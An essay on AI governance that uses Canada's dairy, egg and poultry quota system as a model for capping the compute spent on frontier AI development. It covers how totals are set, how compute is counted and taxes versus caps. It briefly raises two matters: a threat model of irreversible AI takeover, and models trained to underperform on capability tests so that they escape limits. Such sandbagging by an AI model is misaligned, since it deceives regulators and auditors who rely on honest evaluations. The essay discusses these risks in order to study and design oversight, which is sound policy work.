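# Canada's Supply Management as a Model for Capping AI Compute

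## Canada's farm quota system and the idea of a cap on AI compute

Canada uses supply management to match its output of milk, poultry and eggs to what Canadians buy. Farmers need a quota to sell these products commercially. A quota is a licence to produce or sell a set amount in a set period, and the individual quotas add up to a national total. High tariffs keep most foreign products out, and farmers receive prices that their marketing boards set or negotiate. The system dates from the early 1970s and covers five products: dairy, chicken, turkey, table eggs and broiler hatching eggs (the fertile eggs that become meat chickens). The bank RBC counts 14,699 farms in the system (about 8% of all farms in Canada), including 9,430 dairy farms.

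The question is whether a similar quota system could cap the computing power that companies use to develop advanced AI. People ask about caps because some of those who build AI want a way to slow it down. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy ideas from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level arrives. The group mainly worries that AI systems will take over AI research and improve faster than anyone can check them, with human extinction or a permanent loss of control as the worst outcomes. A slower pace would give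 safety researchers and governments more time.

Advocates of slowing AI development disagree about how much to slow it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for pacing in an essay published on November 30, 2026, but called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. The two sides also disagree about whether a country can make the risk very small on its own. Lifland thinks that would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

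Anyone who wants to cap an industry has to fix a total, pick a unit, divide the total among competitors, deal with imports, catch cheats and keep members from leaving. The AI proposals only describe these steps, but Canadian dairy and egg farmers and officials have been carrying them out for half a century, across ten provinces that sometimes disagree. The aims differ, however. Canadian boards try to match the total to what buyers want at a price that covers farmers' costs, while an AI cap would hold developers below the amount of compute they want to use in order to delay AI development.

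### Why farmers asked for quotas

Canada's farm quota system was originally a response to surplus. Better machinery, breeding and feed kept raising what a farm could produce, and each farmer who expanded helped push down the price for all of them. *The Farm Products Council of Canada* (Nurse, 2022) describes decades of attempts to solve this problem, including several early failures. Fruit growers in British Columbia's Okanagan Valley organized a cooperative venture in 1913, but it collapsed after the First World War because it had no legal means of restricting supply or keeping non-members out of its markets. Egg producers on the Prairies tried pooling their eggs in the 1920s, but non-members flooded the market there too.

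Farmers then turned to marketing boards, which, unlike cooperatives, can bind every producer of a product in a region by law. But they struggled to find a government with the power to create an effective one. In 1931 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a British Columbia marketing law, in part because it interfered with trade between provinces, which is a federal matter. In 1937 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck down a federal marketing law because it intruded on provincial powers. Provincial boards survived in weaker form, but they could not control products coming in from other provinces.

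In 1964 the prices of eggs and broiler chickens hit new lows, just after advisers had urged farmers to invest heavily to compete. Between 1958 and 1970 the federal government paid egg and poultry producers more than C$14 million in support. In 1970 a new Quebec egg board began to restrict the price, grading and sale of all eggs in the province, including eggs from elsewhere. Ontario and Manitoba retaliated with import controls and seized produce from other provinces. The dispute, which Canadians called the Chicken and Egg War, prompted Parliament to pass the Farm Products Marketing Agencies Act in January 1972. The act let producers set up national agencies that would operate under both federal and provincial law.

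Cattle ranchers, many of them large enough to survive a slump, fought the bill, and Parliament eventually limited the power to manage supply to poultry and poultry products. Dairy had its own arrangements and, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Supply Management in Canada*, became the first commodity with a national supply system in the early 1970s.

Voluntary limits on farm output failed because of outsiders, and compulsory regional limits failed because of neighbouring regions. A group of AI companies that agreed to slow down, or a country that slowed its own companies, would face similar pressure. Egg and poultry farmers, however, lobbied for limits on themselves because lower output meant better prices. It is much less obvious that AI developers would gain as a group from a cap, although the AI Futures Project points out that companies could earn money by serving customers with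 the computing power they no longer use for research.

### The three pillars

*Canada's Supply Management System*, a background paper for Parliament (Heminthavong 2018), lists three rules, usually called pillars, that the system needs to work: production control, pricing mechanisms and import control.

Under production control, a national body sets the total quota for a product and divides it among the provinces, and farmers pay penalties if they miss their own allotment. Under the pricing system, farmers bargain collectively, through their boards, for a minimum price from processors. The price reflects production costs and market conditions. Import control uses tariff-rate quotas, under which a set volume of foreign product enters at a low or zero tariff and anything beyond it faces a much higher one. Import control causes the most friction abroad. *Executive Summary* (Bialais, Heminthavong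 and colleagues, 2026), a digest of the updated parliamentary study, names the United States and New Zealand among the countries that want more access to the Canadian market.

A made-up example shows why the pillars depend on each other. Suppose Canadians buy 100 crates of eggs a week at $50 a crate, a price that covers farmers' costs, and the boards issue quota for exactly 100 crates. Foreign farmers can deliver eggs for $40 a crate.

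Without import control, buyers switch to the $40 eggs, and Canadian farmers are left with crates they may legally produce but cannot sell at $50. Either the price falls or the boards have to cut everyone's quota each time a shipment arrives. Without production control, the guaranteed $50 leads farmers to produce 130 crates. Somebody must then buy and store the extra 30, or farmers will undercut each other and the price will fall below $50, even with the tariff in place.

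The boards need a target price to decide how much quota to issue, because the amount Canadians buy depends on the price. They might buy 100 crates at $50 each but only 80 at $70. The government also needs the target price to decide how high to set the tariff. Pricing is still the easiest of the three pillars to do without, since the market would set a price for 100 crates sold behind a tariff wall.

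Canada's first egg plan set quotas that became too large as prices rose. Nurse (2021), in *Canada's Rotten Egg Scandal*, writes that the new Canadian Egg Marketing Agency based them on average production from 1967 to 1971, when eggs were cheap, which was 475 million dozen. A dozen cost between 23 and 37 cents in January 1971. By June 1974, inflation and the agency's own price increases had raised that to about 79 cents, and people bought fewer eggs. The agency had also inherited a stockpile, and imports kept arriving during the surplus. It put the extra eggs in warehouses without enough refrigeration, and by late August 1974 newspapers were reporting that 9 million of them had been destroyed.

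Bad storage was the immediate cause of the rot, but the agency would have had far fewer eggs to store if its quotas had matched its prices. Reforms over the next two years addressed all three pillars of supply management. The agency cut production and tightened its penalties, quotas on imported eggs were introduced, and in July 1976 the provinces agreed to let the agency set a national producer price from a formula based on the cost of production. The federal council that supervises the agency commissioned Nurse's 2022 history, and the agency itself, now called Egg Farmers of Canada, helped pay for the research behind the article on the scandal. Readers might therefore discount both works' praise for supply management a little, but the account of what went wrong is harder to discount because it embarrasses the sponsors.

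### Who decides what

Court rulings left neither the federal nor the provincial governments able to run the whole system, so they split the work. For poultry and eggs, national agencies generally set the total quotas, provincial boards deal with individual farms, and a federal council oversees the agencies.

| Body | What it decides or does |
|---|---|
| Farm Products Council of Canada (federal) | Advises the agriculture minister on whether to create an agency; supervises the four national poultry and egg agencies |
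| National agencies for table eggs, turkey, chicken and hatching eggs | Set national production and each province's quota; can penalize overproduction or underproduction |
| Canadian Milk Supply Management Committee | Runs supply management for dairy; the Canadian Dairy Commission, a federal Crown corporation, chairs it |
| Provincial marketing boards | Divide the province's quota among farms; negotiate prices with buyers; set minimum quotas and the rules for transfers |
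| Federal government | Controls imports |

Some products depart from this pattern. Egg prices, for example, follow a national formula. The official purpose is the same for every supply-managed product. The Farm Products Council of Canada's *Supply Management* describes it as avoiding both overproduction and underproduction, while providing a fair income for producers and a stable supply for consumers.

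Producers have a large say in supply management. The 1972 Act required a national agency to have the support of most producers of its commodity and gave producers a majority on the supervising council. After the egg scandal, the minister appointed the council's first consumer representative, Maryon Brechin, a former president of the Consumers' Association of Canada and an open opponent of supply management. She complained publicly that the council had a vested interest in the agencies' success because that success guaranteed its own existence. Her concern was fair, and it would also apply to any AI regulator whose staff and budget depended on the cap it enforced.

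The council was also a weaker overseer than it looked. A parliamentary committee that investigated the rotten eggs found that the council had asked the egg agency for information about the surplus and had made numerous recommendations, but that its limited legal authority had made them less effective.

### What compute is

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, though the word also refers to the hardware itself. The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single step of arithmetic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares a chip's performance, in operations per second, to a car's speed, and the compute that a task uses to the distance travelled. Figures for large models run to around 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

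Developers first use compute to train a model. Training starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a very large amount of text or other data. The computer makes predictions about the data, measures the error, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats the process until the predictions are good. The most expensive stage, pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. Later, cheaper stages teach it to follow instructions, use tools or do particular jobs. Training takes place in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialized chips that work in parallel.

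Running a trained model is called inference. Chips in a data centre do this each time someone asks a chatbot a question. One answer takes far less compute than training, but a popular model answers hundreds of millions of people, so inference over the model's lifetime can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training did.

Research also uses some of the compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, list the activities that make AI more capable: experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training itself, and the inference a company runs internally to support these. They measure compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip. Because chips differ in speed, they convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. A regulator would need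 a similar conversion to add up different companies' chips.

Training with more compute has generally produced better models. Researchers have found mathematical relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and the error in a model's predictions. When developers increase compute along with the amount of data and the size of the model, the error falls fairly smoothly and predictably. Companies responded by using more compute, and the amount used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold every year between 2010 and May 2024.

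Practical abilities improve less smoothly with compute. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement until the answers are exactly right. Even if they are right, this only partly helps someone who has to decide in advance how much compute is safe, because many tasks require an exactly right answer. The link between compute and ability also shifts over time, since better algorithms get more out of each operation.

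Compute still has advantages as a target for regulation. Training requires it, developers can estimate it before a run, and outsiders can verify it afterwards. The chips are so expensive that few organizations can afford to train a leading model. Regulators can count operations or chip-hours, much as a milk inspector counts kilograms of butterfat, but they cannot count "capability" this way.

### Caps and thresholds

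Most compute limits that governments have adopted or considered are per-run thresholds rather than caps. If training one model takes more than a certain amount of compute, its developer has extra duties, such as reporting or safety testing. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI contained the first such threshold, and President Trump later revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one. California's legislature passed a bill with one the same year, but the governor vetoed it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating such a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

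An aggregate cap limits the total compute used by all developers, whereas a threshold applies to each training run separately. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP per run, and ten companies each carry out ten runs of 0.9 × 10^26. Together they use 9 × 10^27 FLOP, but none of their runs reaches the threshold. An aggregate cap of 10^27 would have allowed only eleven of those runs. But a cap on its own would let one company buy up the whole allowance and use it for a single run at ten times the threshold. The threshold therefore matters most to someone who fears one very powerful model, but slowing the whole field requires a cap.

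Supply management caps total production but exempts very small producers. Heminthavong notes that in Ontario anyone may keep up to 99 laying hens, 300 broilers or 50 turkeys without quota. These exemptions don't undermine the national cap as long as few people use them and each produces little. An AI compute cap would probably benefit from similar exemptions for universities and hobbyists, as long as they too were few and used little compute.

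Larsen and Dean suggest limiting capabilities research to a 15% share of compute, which they roughly estimate would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by a year if it began in January 2027. The restriction would be severe at first. But a company that doubled its stock of chips could double its research compute and still comply, so a share limit works as an aggregate cap only if something else limits the number of chips.

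Caps on total compute are rarer. The most developed one is in Plan A, the recommended path in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes a passage in which the participating countries limit the growth of their total robot and compute production to fourfold a year. The American cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, with permits issued under it. A cap that quadruples every year is loose compared with a dairy board's, but it still limits the total, and the permits serve as quota.

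Four other proposals are similar enough to be useful. Plan S, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, would postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, potentially for decades. Its text appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Larsen and Dean's compute reallocation plan would have companies disclose how they use their compute, with an independent auditor verifying the figures, and then shift much of that compute away from capabilities research. An article published by the World Economic Forum proposes risk-weighted permits for AI. A paper on AI cap-and-trade borrows from emissions markets, where a regulator sets a total and firms buy and sell shares of it.

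No published proposal, including these five, appears to use the Canadian system as its template. The comparison is therefore between the farm system's record and the AI plans most similar to that system.

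## How the total is set

The Canadian Dairy Commission starts its calculation of the national milk quota with an estimate of how much butterfat, the fat in milk, the Canadian market needs. It calls this figure total requirements. It then subtracts imports, and what remains is the total quota. The Canadian Dairy Commission's *2024-2025 Annual Report* gives the figures for five dairy years, which run from August to July, in millions of kilograms of butterfat:

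| Dairy year | Total requirements | Imports | Total quota | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 410.74 | 12.82 | 397.92 | 396.04 |
| 2021–22 | 412.18 | 15.17 | 397.01 | 395.96 |
| 2022–23 | 416.76 | 17.70 | 399.05 | 404.59 |
| 2023–24 | 436.04 | 25.61 | 410.43 | 412.17 |
| 2024–25 | 449.13 | 26.31 | 422.82 | 425.17 |

In 2024–25 the market needed 449.13 million kilograms and 26.31 million came from abroad, so Canadian farms got quota for the other 422.82 million. (In January 2025 the commission began counting some cheese imports that it used to leave out. This adds 5 to 6 million kilograms to both requirements and imports, so the quota stays the same.)

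In principle the sum should also include exports and changes in stocks. Farms have to produce the milk for any planned exports, but the published calculation doesn't list it separately. The commission handles stocks mostly outside the formula. It buys butter from processors in spring and summer, stores it, and sells it back in the fall, when demand is higher. Over 2024–25 its butter stocks grew from 10,872 to 17,229 tonnes. Farms produced 2.35 million kilograms more butterfat than the total quota that year, and the industry used the extra to rebuild stocks.

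Those stocks had run low a few years earlier. *CDC Projecting Up to Four Per Cent Increase in Total Demand* (2022), a dairy industry article, reported projected butter stocks of 23,000 tonnes for July 2022, against a target of 35,000. Production exceeded the quota in each of the next three dairy years.

### How often the total changes

The Canadian Dairy Commission recalculates the total every month, using a method set by the Canadian Milk Supply Management Committee. Until October 2018, the method used a rolling 12-month figure for demand. According to the commission, the committee had designed it for steady growth of 1–2% a year, and the quota lagged when demand began to grow faster. The committee then switched to measuring demand month by month. The new totals varied a lot, and the one for November 2018 was 12% higher than the one for August.

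Provincial boards decide when to pass these movements on to farmers, so farmers don't experience every one. Alberta Milk's *Historical Quota and Incentive Day Issuance Adjustments* (2025) shows a 3% cut in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, followed by three increases later that year that more than reversed it. The board then didn't change farm quotas again until February 2024. It can also issue "incentive days", which let farmers ship extra days' worth of milk without a permanent increase in quota. Alberta farmers got two a month from October 2024 to August 2025.

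Forecasts still matter, because a farmer needs time to add cows. The commission reports that its forecasting models for 2024–25 ended the year 0–1.3% below actual demand. Slides from the Canadian Dairy Commission (2026) show that requirements grew by 3.3% that year, more than it had forecast, and project growth of 1–2% for 2025–26. Its forecasts have been less accurate in some years. In early 2022, the commission projected growth of up to 4% that year, but requirements rose by only 0.4% in the dairy year that ended in July 2022 and by 1.1% in the next.

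All decisions of the milk committee require consensus among the provinces. A formula makes this requirement easier to meet, because the provinces can agree on the method once and the commission can then calculate the total each month. Without a comparable formula, the parties to an AI agreement might have to renegotiate the total at every revision.

### Price comes before quantity

A demand forecast requires a price, as the egg example in the previous section showed, and dairy officials base the milk price on farmers' costs. Every year the commission surveys farms on their production costs and enters the results into a national pricing formula, along with the consumer price index, a measure of general inflation. By law the commission aims to give efficient producers a fair return on their labour and investment, so a farm with unusually high costs isn't guaranteed to cover them.

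The formula can lower prices as well as raise them. After the October 2024 review, the farm price fell by 0.0237% on February 1, 2025, which is less than one cent a litre. Milk sells at different prices depending on the product it goes into, and farmers pool the revenue so that each gets an average price.

In the egg example, Canadians bought 100 crates a week at $50 and 80 at $70. Suppose feed becomes more expensive and the cost formula raises the price from $50 to $60. If demand falls evenly between $50 and $70, Canadians now buy 90 crates, and the boards have to cut everyone's quota by 10% even though nobody's taste for eggs has changed. The egg agency of the early 1970s failed to make such cuts in time.

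In an ordinary market, a surplus pushes the price down. Because the dairy system fixes the price, a surplus instead goes into storage as butter, and a shortage drains the stocks. The commission therefore watches butter and cheese stocks and adjusts its production target when they drift.

### What an AI total could match

An AI regulator who copied the dairy method would estimate how much compute developers want at the going price and issue permits for that much. That cap would not slow development unless the regulator set it below the estimate.

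This removes the feedback that dairy officials use. Developers short of compute would complain whether or not the cap was sensible, and they are already short of it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement in a filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. Permit prices wouldn't help much either. In Plan A's scenario for 2032, American robot permits cost around $200,000 each. That price shows how much companies want to build robots, but nobody could tell from it whether the cap is low enough to be safe.

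The AI Futures Project suggests replacing the missing signal with tests of the best models' capabilities, including models that companies have not released. The government would tighten or loosen its compute limits according to the results. Companies might train their models to underperform on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably catch this. A bigger problem is that a regulator would find too much capability only after the model exists, and could not set the excess aside the way a dairy official can store surplus butter and cut the next month's quota.

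Another option is to match the total to a level of risk. In an example from the AI Futures Project, outside assessors estimate that AI developed at full speed would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly every cognitive task. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75%. They think regulation could lower this to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. Split among three leading companies, the 40% comes to roughly 1% per company per month. The group concedes that this is an enormous risk to permit, and notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

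A risk target resembles the dairy method in that officials start with the result they want and work back to a quantity. But they would need to know how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much depends on this number. The paper adds a deadline to the AI Futures Project's example: development may take at most a year longer than at full speed, for a total of 30 months. By the end, an unprotected model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all of a company's compute went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole job would take about 17 months.

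That seems to fit comfortably within 30 months, but the company also has to spend compute on development, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan's central assumption, no policy can meet the deadline and stay under the risk ceiling. Dairy forecasters worry about errors of 1 or 2%, but a regulator with a risk target could easily be wrong by a factor of two about the productivity of safety research, the most important number in the calculation.

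### Limits on growth and on research

Plan A limits growth instead of estimating a safe total. Its limit of fourfold growth a year leads to the American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, alongside 80 million robots.

These numbers are generous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each counts as about one H100, the American cap alone is roughly 250 times the world's present stock, a level that stock would reach in four years if it quadrupled every year. Canada's milk quota grew by 27.7% over the decade to August 2024 (Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada, 2025), whereas compute that quadrupled every year for a decade would grow about a million times.

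Such a cap slows growth only if compute would otherwise grow faster than the cap allows. Gan's models assume that compute would grow fourfold a year without a cap, in line with the historical trend in training compute. At that rate Plan A's limit would hardly matter, but it does in the scenario because AI and robots have made production much faster by then, and companies are desperate for permits.

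*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers one way to estimate the effect. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the paper's theory, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The rate is exponential, so slowing from sixteenfold to fourfold growth a year counts as halving it. If compute would otherwise have grown sixteenfold a year, the time horizon should take roughly twice as long to double under Plan A's limit. The evidence comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and applying it to an economy full of robots is a leap.

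Larsen and Dean's plan instead caps capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. In their sample disclosure, a company uses 66% of its compute for this research, if the customer traffic it trains on is included. Going from 66% to 15% would mean dividing its research compute by 4.4.

AI progress would slow by less than that. In Gan's models, the pace of research depends on the square root of research compute, multiplied by the ability of the AI doing the research. Halving the compute therefore reduces the pace to about 71% of its previous level, and dividing the compute by 4.4 reduces it to about 48%. The slowdown also fades as companies add chips. With fourfold growth a year, a company under the cap would regain its old amount of research compute after about 13 months.

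Gan's equation also gives a delay. At a fixed share, research capacity doubles every year, so the research effort a company accumulates over *t* years is proportional to 2^t − 1. A development period that would take 1.5 years at full speed needs 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83 units of effort. Under the cap, effort builds up at 48% of the old rate, so:

0.48 × (2^t − 1) = 1.83

This gives *t* = 2.27 years, a delay of about nine months. That delay is close enough to Larsen and Dean's estimate of one year to make theirs believable, although the square root is an assumption. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

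The AI Futures Project points out another weakness of a fixed share, which is that most of the extra time comes early, while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have the time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research. A regulator could start with a loose share and tighten it, but would have to do so just as research was becoming most valuable to the companies.

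### Why limits on single runs leave the total open

Several proposed treaties have much stricter limits than these, but they apply to individual training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which ban training runs above a set size. MIRI's draft treaty has the lowest limit, 10^24 FLOP. *Building the Pause Button* sets it at 10^25, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10^27.

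Like the thresholds described earlier, these limits don't cap the number of runs, and the world has enough chips for a great many. Suppose each of the world's 20.2 million AI chips does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 during training. Together they would do about 8 × 10^21 operations a second, or around 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP a year. That is enough for about 250 runs at the 10^27 limit, 25,000 at 10^25, or 250,000 at 10^24. Doubling the number of chips would double the number of legal runs possible.

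Per-run limits also do little to slow research, since companies can test new ideas in many small experiments. MIRI's draft and *Building the Pause Button* address this by also capping chip production, which eventually limits total compute.

### Would a tax work better?

A regulator who wants less of something can cap it or tax it. The economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper, *Prices vs. Quantities*, compares the two when the regulator is unsure how much a restriction will cost firms. With a tax, the regulator knows what firms will pay per unit but not how much they will produce, while a cap settles the quantity but leaves the cost uncertain. Dairy officials fix both the price and the quantity, using butter stocks to absorb the difference.

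Applied to compute, Weitzman's result needs three quantities. The value to developers of one more unit of compute falls by *b* with each unit they already have. The harm from one more unit rises by *h* with each unit in use. The regulator knows these slopes but misjudges how much developers value compute, by a random amount with variance σ². If both lines are straight, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is:

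Δ = σ²(b − h) / 2b²

So a tax is better when *b* is larger than *h*, and a cap is better when *h* is larger than *b*.

Suppose *b* is 1, *h* is 3, and developers value each unit of compute at $10 more than the regulator thought. Under a tax, they use 10 units more than the regulator planned. Those units are worth $50 more to them than the tax they pay, but do $150 more harm than the tax covers, so society is $100 worse off than under a cap at the planned amount. If *h* were only 0.5, the harm beyond what the tax covers would be $25, and society would be $25 better off under the tax than under the cap.

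People who want to cap AI often stress that the harm could be both sudden and hard to predict, but only suddenness favours a cap in Weitzman's formula. Uncertainty about the harm drops out, because neither a tax nor a cap adjusts to it. Uncertainty also tends to weaken the case for a cap by making expected harm rise more gradually. Suppose AI becomes catastrophic once research compute passes some danger point. If regulators knew roughly where that was, harm would rise very steeply there, and a cap just below it would be much safer than a tax. But if the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 units, each extra unit adds the same 0.1% chance of disaster. The expected harm then rises at a constant rate, so *h* is zero and the formula favours a tax. The per-run limits in the four treaties differ by a factor of 1,000, which suggests that nobody knows the danger point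 very precisely.

A better argument for a cap is that surprises about what compute is worth to AI developers are probably correlated with surprises about how dangerous it is, whereas the formula assumes they are unrelated. If someone discovers a training method that gets far more out of each chip, compute becomes more valuable to developers and very likely more dangerous. Under a tax, they would then buy more of it just when each unit did more harm. To account for this, we subtract the covariance of the two surprises, divided by *b*, from the advantage of the tax. This correction is largest when *b* is small, meaning that the value of another unit of compute to developers hardly falls as they get more. That seems true of companies racing each other to build the most capable model.

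Weitzman's formula also measures average losses from fairly modest errors, so it does not cover errors large enough to cause human extinction. Someone who thinks one large overshoot could be fatal will care less about the average loss than about how large the overshoot could get. A cap that the regulator can enforce limits the overshoot, while under a tax its size depends on how much developers can spend.

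Taxes may suit other parts of the problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI's economic risks, proposes taxing the tokens (pieces of text) that AI systems produce, to offset the work they displace. It rejects a tax on FLOP because a company that halved the computing needed for the same output would halve its tax bill while displacing just as much work. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, combines limits on compute for AI research with a tax on deploying models above a certain capability. This division seems sensible because the government can raise a deployment tax the year after setting it too low, whereas setting a research tax too low may lead to a dangerous model years earlier than planned.

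## What the quota counts, from butterfat to computing operations

Canada measures both the national dairy total and each farmer's quota in kilograms of butterfat. One unit of quota lets a farm ship one kilogram of butterfat a day, slightly less than a typical cow produces. A cow that gives 30 litres of milk a day, with 4.2 kilograms of fat per 100 litres, produces 1.26 kilograms of butterfat, so a farm needs about 80 such cows to fill 100 units of quota.

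Every two days or so, a truck driver who is also licensed to grade milk checks the smell and temperature of a farm's milk, measures the volume in the tank and takes a sample. A laboratory tests the sample for fat, protein and other solids. If the driver collects 5,000 litres after two days and the laboratory finds 4.2 kilograms of fat per 100 litres, the farm has shipped 210 kilograms of butterfat, or 105 a day. The marketing board counts that amount against the farm's quota.

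Processors pay for milk according to what is in it, so they have a reason to object if the fat reading is too high, and farmers do if it is too low. Nobody buys the computing that an AI company does for its own research, so no buyer can dispute the count. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider's bill shows only how many chip-hours it used, not what it used them for.

### The surplus of skim milk

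Fat makes up about a third of the solids in milk. The rest, called non-fat solids, is mostly protein and lactose (milk sugar), and a cow can't produce the fat without them. A kilogram of butter contains about 0.8 kilograms of fat, the amount in 20 kilograms of milk at 4% fat. The skim milk left behind contains about 1.8 kilograms of non-fat solids.

Farms that produce enough fat to meet Canadian demand for butter and cream also produce more non-fat solids than the country wants. Processors dry much of the surplus into skim milk powder and sell some of it cheaply as animal feed or abroad. Since 2020, Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico has required it to charge exporters for powder above a set volume, which makes the surplus harder to get rid of. Some provincial boards also pay farmers less, or nothing, for non-fat solids beyond a certain ratio to fat, which encourages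 farmers to choose cows and feed that give milk with more fat relative to other solids.

A quota on AI research could have a similar by-product. Companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so chips that a cap takes out of research would need another use. Larsen and Dean want most of them to serve customers, but some customers would use the extra capacity for their own AI research.

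### Counting hens instead of eggs

Egg farmers usually hold quota in laying hens. The national total is in dozens of eggs, and provincial boards convert it into a number of hens using an average laying rate. Hens are easier to count than eggs because they stay in the barn, while a farmer can sell a few cartons at the gate without reporting the sale.

The drawback of counting hens is that each hen lays more eggs as breeding and feed improve. Suppose each hen lays 25 dozen eggs a year, so a farm with quota for 20,000 hens produces 500,000 dozen. If the rate rises to 26 dozen, the farm produces an extra 20,000 dozen without adding a hen. To hold output at 500,000 dozen, the board would have to cut the farm's quota to 19,231 hens. When demand is growing, the board can avoid the cut by issuing less new quota than it otherwise would.

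A quota that counts hens also affects how farmers run their barns. Because it limits how many hens they can keep, farmers earn more by keeping only the most productive breeds and replacing hens as soon as their laying drops off. If the quota counted eggs, farmers would do this only if it made the eggs cheaper to produce.

A hen quota caps an input, while a butterfat quota caps an output. Inputs tend to be easier to count, but a regulator has to keep adjusting for changes in how much each unit can produce. An AI regulator could count chips, electricity or computing operations, all of which are inputs. Chips are the most like hens, since each new generation does more work per hour. A cap on operations accounts for faster chips but not for better algorithms. Capping the output would mean capping capability scores.

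### Two ways to count a training run

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, describe two ways to estimate the compute in a training run. One starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's adjustable weights. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

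The other method starts from the hardware:

FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is often below half, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Meta published the numbers needed for both calculations when it released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

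6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Training took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. Meta reported utilisation of 38–43%. At 40%, the hardware method gives:

(3.084 × 10^7) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware figure is about 16% higher, with a gap of 10% at the bottom of Meta's range and 25% at the top. Some of the gap probably comes from time when the chips were reserved but not making progress. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch of training.

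A gap of this size hardly matters for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since Llama is far above it by either method. It would matter more under an aggregate cap, where companies would argue over every percentage point. A regulator would have to pick one method for everyone, or each company would use whichever gave it the lower number.

The model method can produce a much larger error if the regulator counts the wrong parameters. Many recent models use only a small part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate uses the 37 billion and comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European threshold, but counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

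### What to include

The six-operation formula was designed for pre-training, but companies now do a lot of their computing outside that stage. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter, because the weights don't change during generation, but the model may generate far more tokens than it learns from.

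Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the company trains it on the best 1 trillion. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and adjusting the weights takes 0.6 × 10^24. A rule that counted only the weight adjustments would miss 77% of the compute.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, raises a similar problem. If one model writes text that a company uses to train five others, a regulator who counts compute per model has to decide whether the compute used to write that text counts toward all five. The regulator also has to decide when fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular job, produces a new model.

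The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under the act's preamble, that total includes any computing meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate the total from either the model or the hardware, with an error of up to 30%. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

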